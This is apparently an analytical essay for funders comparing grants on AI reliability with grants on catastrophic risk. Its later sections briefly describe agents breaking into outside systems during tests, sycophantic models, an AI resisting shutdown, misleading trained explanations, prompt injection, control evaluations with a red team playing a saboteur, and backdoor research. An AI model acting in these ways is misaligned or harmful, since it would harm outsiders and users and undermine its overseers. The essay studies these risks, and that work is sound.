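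Who is asked matters at least as much. The Harvard audience's median was ten times that of the AI researchers, probably largely because people worried about AI are more likely to attend a talk about it. Individual researchers' estimates call for the same caution. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He knows the technology well, but people who think the danger is small rarely choose to work on alignment.

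Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, found that only 3.4% named existential risk and another 4.0% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%. She concludes that researchers' worries are much more immediate than the headlines suggest.

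Her result is compatible with the 5% and 10% medians. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and a 90% chance of destroying many jobs might well write "jobs". The survey also gives little support for funding reliability research, because only 4.0% of respondents named hallucination or other limits on performance, barely more than named existential risk.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a view about policy, and someone could hold it whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or 50%.

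Whether the risk of extinction is 2% or 10% doesn't decide the comparison with reliability work. To match that work, a grant aimed at extinction risk would have to remove about 1/360,000 of the risk if the risk is 2%, or 1/1,800,000 if it is 10%. How much a grant can reduce the risk is far less certain than either figure.

### Can anyone show that a grant reduces the risk?

Shulman and Thornley's figure of a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is a judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the available evidence, and claim that their programme would prevent a catastrophe within the decade in at least one in every 1,000. They call this a low bar and say 0.5 points is a better estimate, but admit that a full defence would need more space than they have.

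No experiment could confirm that a single grant reduced catastrophic risk. If a foundation spends $1 million and humanity survives, nobody will know whether the money helped. The grant could still have reduced the risk, even though nobody can measure the effect. Bostrom similarly argues that the risk itself is not negligible just because nobody can put a precise number on it.

The field as a whole is easier to judge. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over ten years for AI safety and governance, which would pay for 10,000 grants of $1 million. If together they cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the average grant cuts it by one in a million. That is 18 times the threshold, assuming the reliability project also costs $1 million. The average grant would only match the reliability project if the whole $10 billion cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, so a funder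 who expects less than that from the field should prefer the reliability project.

Some grants might increase the risk, for example by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. A funder who expects this harm to be almost as large as the benefits could estimate that the average effect is close to zero.

The benefits of reliability research are uncertain too, since there could plausibly be anywhere from the low hundreds to tens of thousands of serious injuries a year. But a developer can compare a chatbot's answers before and after a fix, so a funder can find out fairly soon that a project has failed and stop paying for it. Research on catastrophe can also fail visibly, for instance when a method for detecting deception doesn't work, but the funder can't observe how much a working method reduces the chance of disaster.

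### Small chances of enormous losses

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the argument for prioritizing extinction risk to Pascal's wager. The wager holds that the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists. By the same reasoning, an infinite loss matters more than everything else if its probability is above zero. They think extinction by a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely and that money and attention are too limited to make it a global priority, though they still want some research on it.

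One argument that AI is unlikely to kill everyone is that AI systems depend on people to mine metals, run power stations and build chip factories, so a system that killed everyone would destroy its own means of support. Automating all of this would take a long time, giving people many chances to notice and intervene. A funder persuaded by this might wait for clearer signs of danger. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, respond that even twenty years would be little time to build the international institutions that such technology requires.

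The comparison with Pascal fits Bostrom's figures better than it fits the 8 billion people now alive. That number is large but finite, and the surveys put the chance of catastrophe in whole percentages. Only the chance that one grant makes the difference is tiny. Inspecting a single bolt on a bridge is also very unlikely to prevent a collapse, yet a town has good reason to pay for inspections. If the town ignored every chance below one in a million, it would reject the inspection of each bolt and so inspect none of them.

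Some philosophers, such as Hayden Wilkinson in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), defend the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently vast benefit is better than any modest benefit that is certain. One of Wilkinson's arguments uses a series of trades. A 99% chance of saving a million people seems better than saving 1,000 for certain, and a 98% chance of saving a billion seems better still. If saving some larger number always makes up for a slightly lower chance, the trades can continue until the chance of success is almost zero. And if each option is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first.

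The only ways to avoid that conclusion are to say that at some point no gain, however great, can make up for a slight drop in probability, or that "better than" doesn't carry over from one step to the next. Both are awkward, but many people find it more awkward to let a one in a trillion chance decide how they spend their money. A funder who feels that way can decline to act on Bostrom's numbers and still take the 1 in 18 million chance seriously.

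Attitudes to risk can favour either project. A funder who hates spending money with nothing to show for it will prefer the fix, because it is very likely to save somebody and the rival will almost certainly save nobody. A funder who cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes will prefer the rival, even if both projects have the same expected value.

### Small harms to many people

Most people would not let one person die to spare a billion people a mild headache. If they are right, some harms are too small to outweigh a death, however many people suffer them. Thorstad lists such limits on aggregating harms among the possible objections to prioritising existential risk, but they can also count against reliability work.

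Most of the recorded harms are minor, such as an invented reference or a wrong refund. If no number of small harms can outweigh a large one, even a million of these errors give a funder no reason to pass up a real chance of saving a life. Someone defending the reliability grant would then have to rely on the serious injuries and deaths, for which the evidence is weakest.

For deaths, the answer depends on whether the funder assesses people's claims before or after the outcome is known. After a catastrophe, each of the 8 billion dead would have lost as much as each of the 450, so no one's claim is too small to count. The funder would then discount the 8 billion for how unlikely the grant is to save them, and favor whichever number is larger.

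Before the event, each person has only a chance of benefiting. Suppose the 100 million consultations a year in the example come from 20 million people. The fix cuts each user's risk of death by 450 in 20 million, or about 1 in 44,000. A rival project at the threshold cuts everyone's risk by 1 in 18 million. Both save the same expected number of lives, but each user gains about 400 times as much from the fix. If a funder should put the strongest individual claims first, it should choose the fix, even if the rival would do several times as much good in total.

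Neither approach is obviously correct. A government that judges dangers by each person's risk can neglect one that threatens everyone slightly, even when addressing it could prevent far more deaths.

### Duties to people a product has hurt

Expected value calculations give all victims equal weight, but ordinary morality often doesn't. If the allegations about Bowen Wan are true, OpenAI owes her parents something it does not owe a stranger, and reducing the risk of extinction would not fulfill that duty. Thorstad mentions reparative duties (duties to make up for past wrongs) as another reason someone might give for not putting the far future first.

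These duties apply mainly to the company. A foundation that had no part in building or selling ChatGPT has not wronged her parents, although one whose money comes from shares in an AI company might feel some responsibility. The company would owe them compensation or an honest account of what happened, whereas a grant for research on safer medical answers would help other people, who can't be identified yet.

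The duty to identifiable victims supports lawsuits and compensation better than it supports research, because research helps future victims, and those of a faulty chatbot are as anonymous as those of a catastrophe. People in both groups could also complain that a company had exposed them to danger without their consent. Chatbot users did choose to use the product, but someone harmed because a landlord or former partner acted on a chatbot's answer did not.

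### What the next dollar buys

However large a problem is, the value of the next grant depends on what other people have already paid for.

Suppose a foundation's best $1 million grant on catastrophic risk cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million, and each further grant achieves 5% less than the one before. The first 57 grants beat the 1 in 18 million threshold, but the 58th falls short, so the foundation would save more lives by paying for the fix instead. The example assumes that later grants achieve less, but in a young field a grant can also make others more useful, for example by training people who go on to do better work.

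The cost of saving each life can matter more than the size of the problem. If Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme cuts the risk by 0.1 points, it prevents at least 5 million deaths worldwide on average, at about $80,000 each. At their preferred 0.5 points, the cost is $16,000 each. Suppose the invented fix costs $2 million. If it saves 450 lives, each costs about $4,400, and if it saves 150, each costs about $13,300. In both cases, the fix saves more lives per dollar than the programme does on average, even though the programme addresses a much larger problem.

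That comparison puts the programme at a disadvantage, because much of its cost goes on pandemics and because, as Shulman and Thornley point out, its best parts are more cost-effective than the average. If $10 billion of AI safety and governance work could produce the 0.1 percentage-point cut in risk by itself, each life saved would cost $2,000, and the fix would be less cost-effective. The result depends on assumptions that nobody can check closely, so the claim that catastrophic risk is bigger isn't enough to settle the matter.

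### Splitting a budget between moral views

A funder may not know whether future people count equally, whether small harms add up, or whether the strongest individual claims should come first. One approach is to treat moral views like uncertain facts and maximise expected value across them. Suppose that on one view, a dollar spent on preventing catastrophe does 1,000 units of good and a dollar spent on reliability does 1, while on another view the figures are 1 and 10. A funder who gives the first view only a 5% chance of being right expects about 51 units per dollar from preventing catastrophe (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) and fewer than 10 from reliability. All the money goes to preventing catastrophe, even though the funder thinks the first view is probably wrong, because its much larger numbers outweigh its low probability.

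That method also assumes that both views measure good in the same units, and it isn't clear why they would. A funder could instead give each view a share of the budget that matches their confidence in it. With $10 million, someone who is 60% confident in a view that favours work on catastrophic risk and 40% confident in one that favours helping present victims would give $6 million to the first cause and $4 million to the second. Open Philanthropy has called its version of this approach "worldview diversification".

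Splitting the budget between views prevents all the money from going to one view just because the stakes would be higher if it were true. But the shares are somewhat arbitrary, since a funder who divides one view into two similar ones may be tempted to give the pair more money. Keeping to the shares would also be wasteful when the next grant in one area is clearly better on every view the funder takes seriously.

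Even then, a funder that puts people now alive first wouldn't necessarily spend the $4 million on AI, because it could help them in many other ways. Thorstad cites a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could prevent one death from malaria. To match that, a fix that saves 450 lives can cost at most $2.25 million, and one that saves 150 can cost at most $750,000. This comparison matters to any foundation that isn't restricted to funding AI safety.

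## Would companies do this work anyway?

Even a grant for the hypothetical $2 million fix that saves 450 lives is wasted if the chatbot's maker would have paid for the fix anyway. How likely that is depends on what the company gains by preventing the harm, which varies widely from one failure to another.

### What customers will pay for

People who use chatbots dislike errors. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude about their hopes and fears for AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Unreliability was the most common concern in the resulting report, *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026). It came up in 26.7% of interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). The category includes invented citations and the chore of checking answers. One Brazilian employee described taking photographs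 to convince a chatbot that it was wrong.

The interviewees had all chosen to use Claude and were willing to talk to it about AI, so they don't represent the general public. But they are customers Anthropic could lose, so their complaints are good evidence of commercial pressure. The survey can't show how strong that pressure is, because nobody asked them what they would pay for fewer errors.

Developers spend money on these problems. OpenAI paid for its work on users in distress, and Anthropic paid for its jailbreak classifiers. There is also a market for protecting AI systems from attack. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. Both acquired companies sold tools for testing and defending AI systems to businesses that had their own systems to protect.

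### When other people bear the cost

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who decide whether to prevent it. Suppose a company bears 20% of the harm its chatbot does, through refunds, lost customers and legal bills, and other people bear the rest. A fix that costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of harm is worth making, but it would save the company only $600,000. The company would end up $400,000 worse off, so it doesn't make the fix.

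A company that bears 20% of the harm saves 20 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents, so a fix must prevent $5 of harm per $1 spent to break even. The company will pay for fixes that prevent at least that much, and fixes that prevent between $1 and $5 go undone. More generally, the break-even point for a company that bears a share *s* of the harm is 1/*s* dollars of harm prevented per dollar spent.

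| Share of the harm the company bears | Harm a fix must prevent per $1 before the company will pay |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1 |
| 20% | $5 |
| 5% | $20 |
| 1% | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 |

But at 20%, the company has already made every fix that prevents at least $5 of harm per $1, so a funder can choose only among fixes that prevent less. If preventing a death is worth $7 million, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, then bed nets that prevent one for $5,000 produce $1,400 of benefit per $1. A foundation that can spend its money on anything therefore has little reason to buy a fix that prevents $4 of harm per $1.

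The invented fix raises the opposite problem. If each death is valued at $7 million, 450 deaths amount to $3.15 billion of harm, so the $2 million fix prevents about $1,575 of harm per dollar. A company that bore 0.1% of that harm would save $3.15 million by spending $2 million on the fix itself. A funder who hears about a grant this good should ask why the company hasn't already done the work.

There are several plausible reasons why a company might not do this work. It may bear almost none of the harm, or may not know about the harm because the victims never connected it with the chatbot. The fix may drive customers away. The research may be risky and easy for rivals to copy. A company with a fifth of the market that publishes a new technique gets about a fifth of the benefit, even if it bears all the harm to its own users. If none of these reasons applies, the estimate of lives saved is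 probably too high.

Chatbot errors often harm people who aren't customers. Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal can't punish the company by cancelling a subscription. Judges and opposing lawyers spend hours looking for court cases that a chatbot invented, and no AI company pays for their time. Volunteers who maintain free software have to read reports of bugs that a chatbot made up. Daniel Stenberg, who leads work on the data-transfer tool curl, ended its cash rewards for finding security flaws in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports.

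The 20% figure is invented, and the real share must differ widely between failures. It can even exceed 100%. When Operator bought Geoffrey Fowler eggs without being asked to, it cost him only $31.43, but the bad publicity from his column may well have cost OpenAI more.

### Why tests reward guessing

Competition can also discourage companies from fixing a fault their customers complain about. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep making things up partly because the most popular tests reward them for it. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, so the paper is also an example of a company paying for research on hallucination.

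Kalai and colleagues first explain how the errors arise. A language model starts by learning from a huge collection of text. Spelling follows patterns the model can learn, but birthdays don't, so the model can only know a birthday it has seen and retained. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays at this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes.

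Developers then train the model further, and could use this stage to teach it to say "I don't know". Most tests discourage that answer because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would therefore score 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

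Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 4 of the 40 right, and scores 64. The second ranks higher even though it has made 36 false statements and the first has made none.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, it expects *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from answering. With a penalty of 3 points this is 4*p* − 3, which is above zero only if *p* is above 75%. To make guessing pay only above a confidence of *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*), or 1 point for 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (A misprint in the paper gives 2 for 75%.)

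With a 3-point penalty, the model that guessed would score 64 − 108 = −44, while the cautious one would still score 60. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 got 46% of SimpleQA questions right and 49% wrong, so it would score −101 points per 100 questions. A program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0. The comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-5 wasn't warned of a penalty and might have declined more questions if it had been.

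A company that trains its model to answer "I don't know" rather than guess risks falling behind in the published rankings, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. Kalai and colleagues don't think another specialised hallucination test would change this, because the main tests would still reward guessing. They want the scoring of the main tests changed instead. Academics wrote several of those tests, and changing the scoring should be cheap compared with training a model, so this work looks sensible for a foundation to fund.

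New scoring might not reduce hallucination, though. Kalai and colleagues present a mathematical argument and a review of ten tests, but no experiment in which it did. A company selling to law firms also has good reason to train for caution, whatever the rankings reward. Letting a model search for facts doesn't remove the problem, because when a search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores at least as well as admitting it doesn't know.

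### When agreement pays better than correction

Suppose a man asks two chatbots about a quarrel with his sister. One tells him he was right to stop speaking to her, and the other suggests he owes her an apology. If he goes back to the chatbot that took his side, its maker profits from the worse advice.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, people were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship after a single exchange with a sycophantic model.

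A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues describes an earlier stage, with two experiments and 1,604 participants. The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all of them. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set up one version to be about as sycophantic as commercial models and another to be less so. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

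Warning people that an answer came from an AI doesn't seem to help. The Decoder reports that telling participants this made no difference to the effect, and neither did a more neutral, machine-like tone.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have few incentives to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. That is plausible, but they inferred it from what participants said just after an exchange, and had no data on subscriptions or revenue. Someone who loses a friend after taking a chatbot's advice may feel differently about the chatbot a year later. Users will also accept only so much flattery, as OpenAI discovered when it had to withdraw its April 2025 update.

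Users complained about one chatbot update because its flattery was obvious. They may never complain about a chatbot that quietly takes their side in every quarrel, and the other person in the quarrel, who might complain, isn't the customer. Market pressure is therefore likely to remove obvious flattery but leave much of the more persuasive kind.

Companies sometimes change their products in ways that could reduce engagement. OpenAI's October 2025 update made ChatGPT less likely to encourage emotional dependence. But the update came weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued the company, so legal and public pressure may have contributed as much as user demand.

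### What a false statement costs in court

If courts made AI companies pay for all the harm their products caused, the externality would disappear. But in *Walters v. OpenAI*, the best-known American ruling on a chatbot's false statement, the court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from the group. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that this was false and never published it.

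Walters sued in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the three grounds for the ruling. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Walters had also not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

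OpenAI's work on hallucination helped its defense on the question of fault. As a public figure, Walters had to show actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to prevent and warn about errors as "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut this. He also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. The judge rejected this argument because it would make developers liable for every mistake, however careful they had been.

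The ruling implies that a company can defend itself cheaply by issuing warnings and by showing that it takes at least as much care as its rivals. Goldman's blog points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court will judge it. That gives the leading company little legal reason to take more care than it already does.

The case was also unusually weak. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, stresses that the false statement reached only one reader, who didn't believe it. She thinks a similar lawsuit would struggle in England too, because the claimant has to show serious harm to their reputation. She adds that as people come to trust chatbots more, it will be harder to argue that no reasonable user would take an answer as fact.

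Later rulings have been less favourable to AI companies, though none of those described here awarded damages. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, from linking two publishers to scams. None of the web pages cited in the summaries had made that connection. Google argued that users could check the sources, but the court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026). The post also argues that American law would treat AI output as the company's own, so Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what other people post, would be no defence.

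In July a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who says that Google's AI falsely accused him of rape and other crimes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains that, at this stage, Delaware requires only that the alleged facts be conceivable. Starbuck's claim that the false statements reached 2,843,917 users came from Google's AI, and Google argued that he could not reasonably rely on the output of a system he was suing for making things up. The judge let the claim stand for now and did not yet decide the effect of Google's warnings.

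The most recent ruling concerns a German doctor. When people searched for why he had left his post as a chief physician, Google's AI Mode gave an answer that included a serious criminal allegation. The court proceedings it described were real but involved a different man. The doctor wrote to Google in late August, and in mid-September Google said it would do nothing. On 24 September a court in Aachen ordered Google to stop, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*. Google can still challenge the order. It settled the Munich case before a higher court could rule. In June a Berlin court took the opposite view in a trademark dispute, treating AI Overviews as a new form of search result, although the summary in that case had repeated its sources accurately.

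These rulings probably raise the share of the harm that companies bear, but not evenly. Google might be able to obey the Aachen order by blocking answers about one doctor, while its AI keeps mixing up other people with similar jobs. An article on Mondaq, written before the Starbuck ruling, advises plaintiffs that they will have a stronger case if the company kept repeating a falsehood after they complained. That gives companies a good reason to deal with complaints, but less reason to prevent errors about people who never find out what a chatbot has said.

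Injury suits, such as the one reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, could make errors much more expensive for companies if plaintiffs start to win. Defending even a hopeless case costs money, and OpenAI had at least six lawyers from three firms working on *Walters*.

Insurers may also change the incentives. Claims Journal, a trade magazine, reported growing interest in AI exclusions, clauses that leave AI-related losses out of a policy, in the same month that it published *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A business without cover has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself, so it has more reason to demand a reliable one. But if the business is small, an exclusion could also leave nobody with the money to compensate the victim.

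### What companies publish about products in use

Published research gives a rough idea of what these incentives produce. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It classifies 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, with help from an OpenAI model.

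The researchers then searched all titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in deployed products, such as "hallucinations", "hospital" and "sycophancy". They divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On this measure, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) dealt with these topics, compared with 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6%).

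| Topic | Company papers | Share of company total | University papers | Share of university total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Medical settings | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Effects on behaviour, such as sycophancy and persuasion | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |

Accuracy takes up about twice as large a share of the companies' output as of the universities'. Medicine and misinformation take up a larger share of the universities' output. This fits the idea that companies work hardest on the failures that annoy their customers. However, the numbers are so small that a few more or fewer papers would noticeably change some of the percentages.

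Strauss and colleagues could count only what companies had published, and they left out system cards, the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic report many of their test results. Developers also do a lot of safety work that never appears as a paper. A keyword search misses relevant papers that use other words, and the data end before OpenAI's October 2025 update and the experiments on sycophancy. The 4% is therefore a poor measure of what companies spend, though a better one of what outsiders can read and check.

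The universities' figure is only slightly higher, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues partly blame limited access to data. Companies can see what users ask, how their models respond and when people complain, while outside researchers mostly have to work from press reports and a few old collections of chats. Companies have a reason not to share their data, since detailed records of failures could help people who sue them. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give vetted researchers access to usage data in return for some legal protection. A foundation that funds these researchers still can't make companies share the data.

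### Where a grant would make a difference

Improving average accuracy for paying customers is the clearest case of work that companies will probably fund themselves. Customers ask for it, it affects sales, and it makes up a larger share of companies' published research than of universities'. This is an inference, because no company publishes what it spends on improving accuracy. Still, a funder should want a specific reason before paying for more of this work.

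The case for funding independent measurement is stronger. Most of the evidence that recent fixes work comes from the companies that made them, and a company has little to gain by paying for a test that might embarrass it. A good public test also helps every developer and customer, so whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. The case for funding incident data is similar, because the companies with the most information have legal reasons not to share it, and outsiders have to piece cases together from news stories and court records.

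Work to prevent harm to third parties is probably underfunded too, because companies have less incentive to prevent harm that falls on other people. The defamation cases show that such harm happens, but nobody has measured how much companies spend on preventing it. The argument is weakest for failures that are likely to end in a lawsuit, because companies have begun to bear some of the cost of those.

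The evidence is thinnest for less profitable users. Free users often get smaller models. Companies that make citation checkers will naturally sell them to law firms, although people without a lawyer account for more than half of the American court cases in Vaquill's count. This suggests that less profitable users get less protection than paying clients, but no study described here compares what companies spend on the two groups.

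To compare grants, a funder can multiply the harm a project would prevent by the chance that nobody else would pay for it. Suppose two projects cost $1 million each. A citation checker for law firms would prevent $10 million of harm, but there is a 90% chance that a software company would build it just as quickly without the grant, so the grant would prevent $1 million of harm on average. A free checker for people without lawyers would prevent $4 million of harm, with a 25% chance that someone else would build it, so that grant would prevent $3 million on average. These chances should account for other foundations and governments as well as companies.

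Grants to companies need more care, because a company that receives money for safety research can move its own money to something else, such as making its models more capable. Sharing the cost may work better. In the earlier example, the company would save $600,000 from a $1 million fix that prevents $3 million of harm. A grant of just over $400,000 would make the fix profitable for the company, and each dollar granted would prevent more than $7 of harm, compared with $3 if the foundation paid the full cost. But only the company knows how much it would save, and it has an incentive to say that it can't afford the fix even when it was about to pay for it.

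## Does this work help or compete with work on catastrophic risk?

A grant that makes chatbots more accurate could also raise or lower the chance of a catastrophe, and even a tiny change would matter. In the invented example, saving 450 lives is worth about as much as cutting the chance of human extinction by 1 in 18 million. The fix would therefore be worth about twice as much if it also cut that chance by 1 in 18 million, and would do no net good if it raised the chance by the same amount.

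The effect of this work on catastrophic risk is too small to measure, so a funder can only ask how the work might affect that risk and how plausible each possibility is.

### Research that serves both aims

Jailbreak defences are the clearest example of work that can reduce both present-day harm and catastrophic risk. A company with a classifier that blocks requests for help with a nerve agent could add rules against helping someone threaten a former partner. The method carries over easily, but somebody has to apply it to each problem, because protection against one kind of misuse doesn't automatically extend to others. The model that the AI Security Institute found hard to jailbreak for biological misuse was easy to jailbreak for other harmful requests.

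Defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, may also carry over. For example, an email might tell the agent to forward its owner's bank statements. Control evaluations, one of Open Philanthropy's starred research areas, test whether safeguards would hold if the AI itself were trying to sabotage its developers. One team of researchers designs a system of checks for getting useful work out of the AI, and a second team plays a malicious AI that tries to do harm before the first team catches it. The foundation sees significant overlap between the two kinds of defence. An AI saboteur should be easier to stop than a criminal using prompt injection, because the AI usually loses once it is caught, while the criminal can try again.

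A fix for false citations is much less likely to help reduce catastrophic risk. Software that looks up every cited court case will catch the invented ones, but an AI system pursuing its own goals might cite only real cases, accurately, and leave out the one its user most needed to see.

Calibration falls somewhere in between. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined 29 lines of research that might help prevent human extinction, including getting AI systems to report how confident they are. A well-calibrated system could ask for human help or shut itself down when it was unsure. Developers might also use such a system to estimate whether a powerful new model was safe to release. So research that trains a chatbot to say when it doesn't know somebody's birthday could also be useful when the stakes are much higher. But Critch and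 Krueger point out that reliable safety estimates may be hardest to get for a system that can plan to deceive the people assessing it.

### Harm that comes from skill

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Human mistakes in setting up some of the tests contributed, but less capable agents would not have got in. The break-ins were a present-day harm with real victims, and better models could cause more harm of this kind.

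The advice to leave today's faults to better models therefore doesn't apply to these incidents. The objection that present harms distract from catastrophe doesn't apply either, because an agent that attacks outsiders without permission is a small example of what people worried about catastrophe expect. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy suggested searching for real inputs that lead agents to pursue undesirable goals, and expected the hard part to be finding enough records of what agents do. Detailed records of the 2026 break-ins would help.

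Making agents more reliable would not necessarily have prevented the break-ins. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants. An agent that completed its task in all five runs by breaking into someone else's server would get a perfect score for consistency. They measure rule-breaking but leave it out of the overall reliability score, because averaging could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

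### Fixes that give false confidence

Critch and Krueger argue that solving the safety problems of current systems, such as self-driving cars, could help prevent extinction if the solutions also work on much more powerful AI. If they don't, people may trust them anyway and release a dangerous system.

One of their examples is the off switch. Shutting down a faulty machine works well when the machine is simple. It may be politically impossible once a country depends on the machine to distribute its food, and it may fail if the machine can act to prevent the shutdown. Years of successful shutdowns would then have wrongly taught people to rely on the off switch.

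AI systems that explain their decisions are another example. If developers train a system to give explanations that people find convincing, they are in effect training it to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake. Customers might still like the explanations, and the company might report an improvement.

Researchers can partly guard against false confidence by testing their methods on models they have made worse on purpose. Open Philanthropy funds work on backdoors, in which one team trains a model to misbehave on certain inputs and another tries to detect the problem or fix it. It compares this to a challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately expose volunteers to a disease to test a vaccine. A funder could similarly ask researchers to test a new method for detecting hallucinations on a model trained to lie. Nobody would then have to assume that a method that catches honest mistakes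 also catches lies, though it might still fail on future systems.

### The argument for letting AI fail early

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, go further and argue that safety measures can be dangerous even when they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk would help her climb higher, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones. They present the argument as a puzzle, and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which of its four premises is wrong:

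1. An AI system will certainly fail at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures mean that AI is likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the outcome worse.

A footnote defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. An invented citation and a single death like Bowen Wan's both fall far below that threshold. The argument therefore counts against hallucination research only if the research lets AI become more powerful before the first disaster on that scale.

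Suppose that without some safety measure, AI kills 10,000 people in 2030 and the shock stops anything worse. With the measure, the first disaster comes in 2035 and kills 10 million. The measure looks like a terrible idea even if it has a 99% chance of preventing the 2035 disaster, because the remaining 1% chance of 10 million deaths averages out to 100,000, ten times as many as without the measure.

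But that calculation assumes that the first disaster prevents the second. Let *q* be the chance that it does, and *p* the chance that the safety measure prevents the second disaster. Expected deaths are 10,000 + (1 − *q*) × 10 million without the measure, and (1 − *p*) × 10 million with it. The measure saves lives on average unless *q* exceeds *p* by more than 0.1 percentage points. So the dispute is mostly about whether a disaster would do more than the safety measure to prevent a bigger one later.

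Cappelen and his co-authors discuss a version of this reply. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it means that the first successful attack will be a bigger one. They respond that the AI case is less certain, because there the destruction of the village might lead the town to improve its defences. They add that if AI seems safe it will attract more money, which could bring a final catastrophe closer. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that letting 10,000 people die would make everyone else safer.

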